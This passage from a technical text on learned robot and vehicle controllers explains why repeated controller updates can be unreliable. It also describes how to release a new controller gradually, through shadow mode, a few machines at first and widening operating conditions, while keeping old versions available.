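Repeated updates were also less reliable than they appear from the totals. On the second robot's movement A, the first update broke one case that the original controller had handled, and the second update repaired it. The first update violated the researchers' rule that no update may harm any case, so they raised the limit to two harmed cases. In two repetitions, the system could not make a second update. It may train only on pushes that defeat both the original and the current controller, so it can't train on cases that the original handled but an earlier update broke. Each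 update also adds states that later entry rules must avoid, which leaves less room for new skills.

### Releasing a new controller gradually

A controller that has passed its tests can still fail in real use, so releasing it gradually limits the harm. The release can begin in shadow mode, as with Ali and colleagues' chilled-water controller. The new controller then takes over on a few machines.

Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots and wants to show that a new controller fails less than once in 100 hours. By the same statistical rule as before, this takes about 300 hours of operation without a failure, which five robots can complete in 60 hours. If the controller actually fails once every ten hours, the five robots will have their first failure after two hours on average, and the company can stop the release. If all 1,000 robots had received the controller at once, they would have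 failed about 200 times in those two hours.

With a single machine, the system can introduce a new controller gradually by widening the conditions in which it is used, instead of adding machines. A car might first use its new ice controller only at low speed on empty roads, with strict limits set in the library entry and relaxed as evidence accumulates. The evidence from each stage applies only to the conditions in that stage, so a thousand kilometres at 20 km/h provide little evidence of how the controller will handle a bend at 50 km/h.

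The old version should stay available throughout, both as a standard for comparison and as a controller to return to when the old conditions come back. The system needs to keep the matching input software along with the controller's weights, because a controller trained on last year's camera images may not work after a software update changes the size or colours of the images. The system also needs to test from time to time that the old controller still runs.
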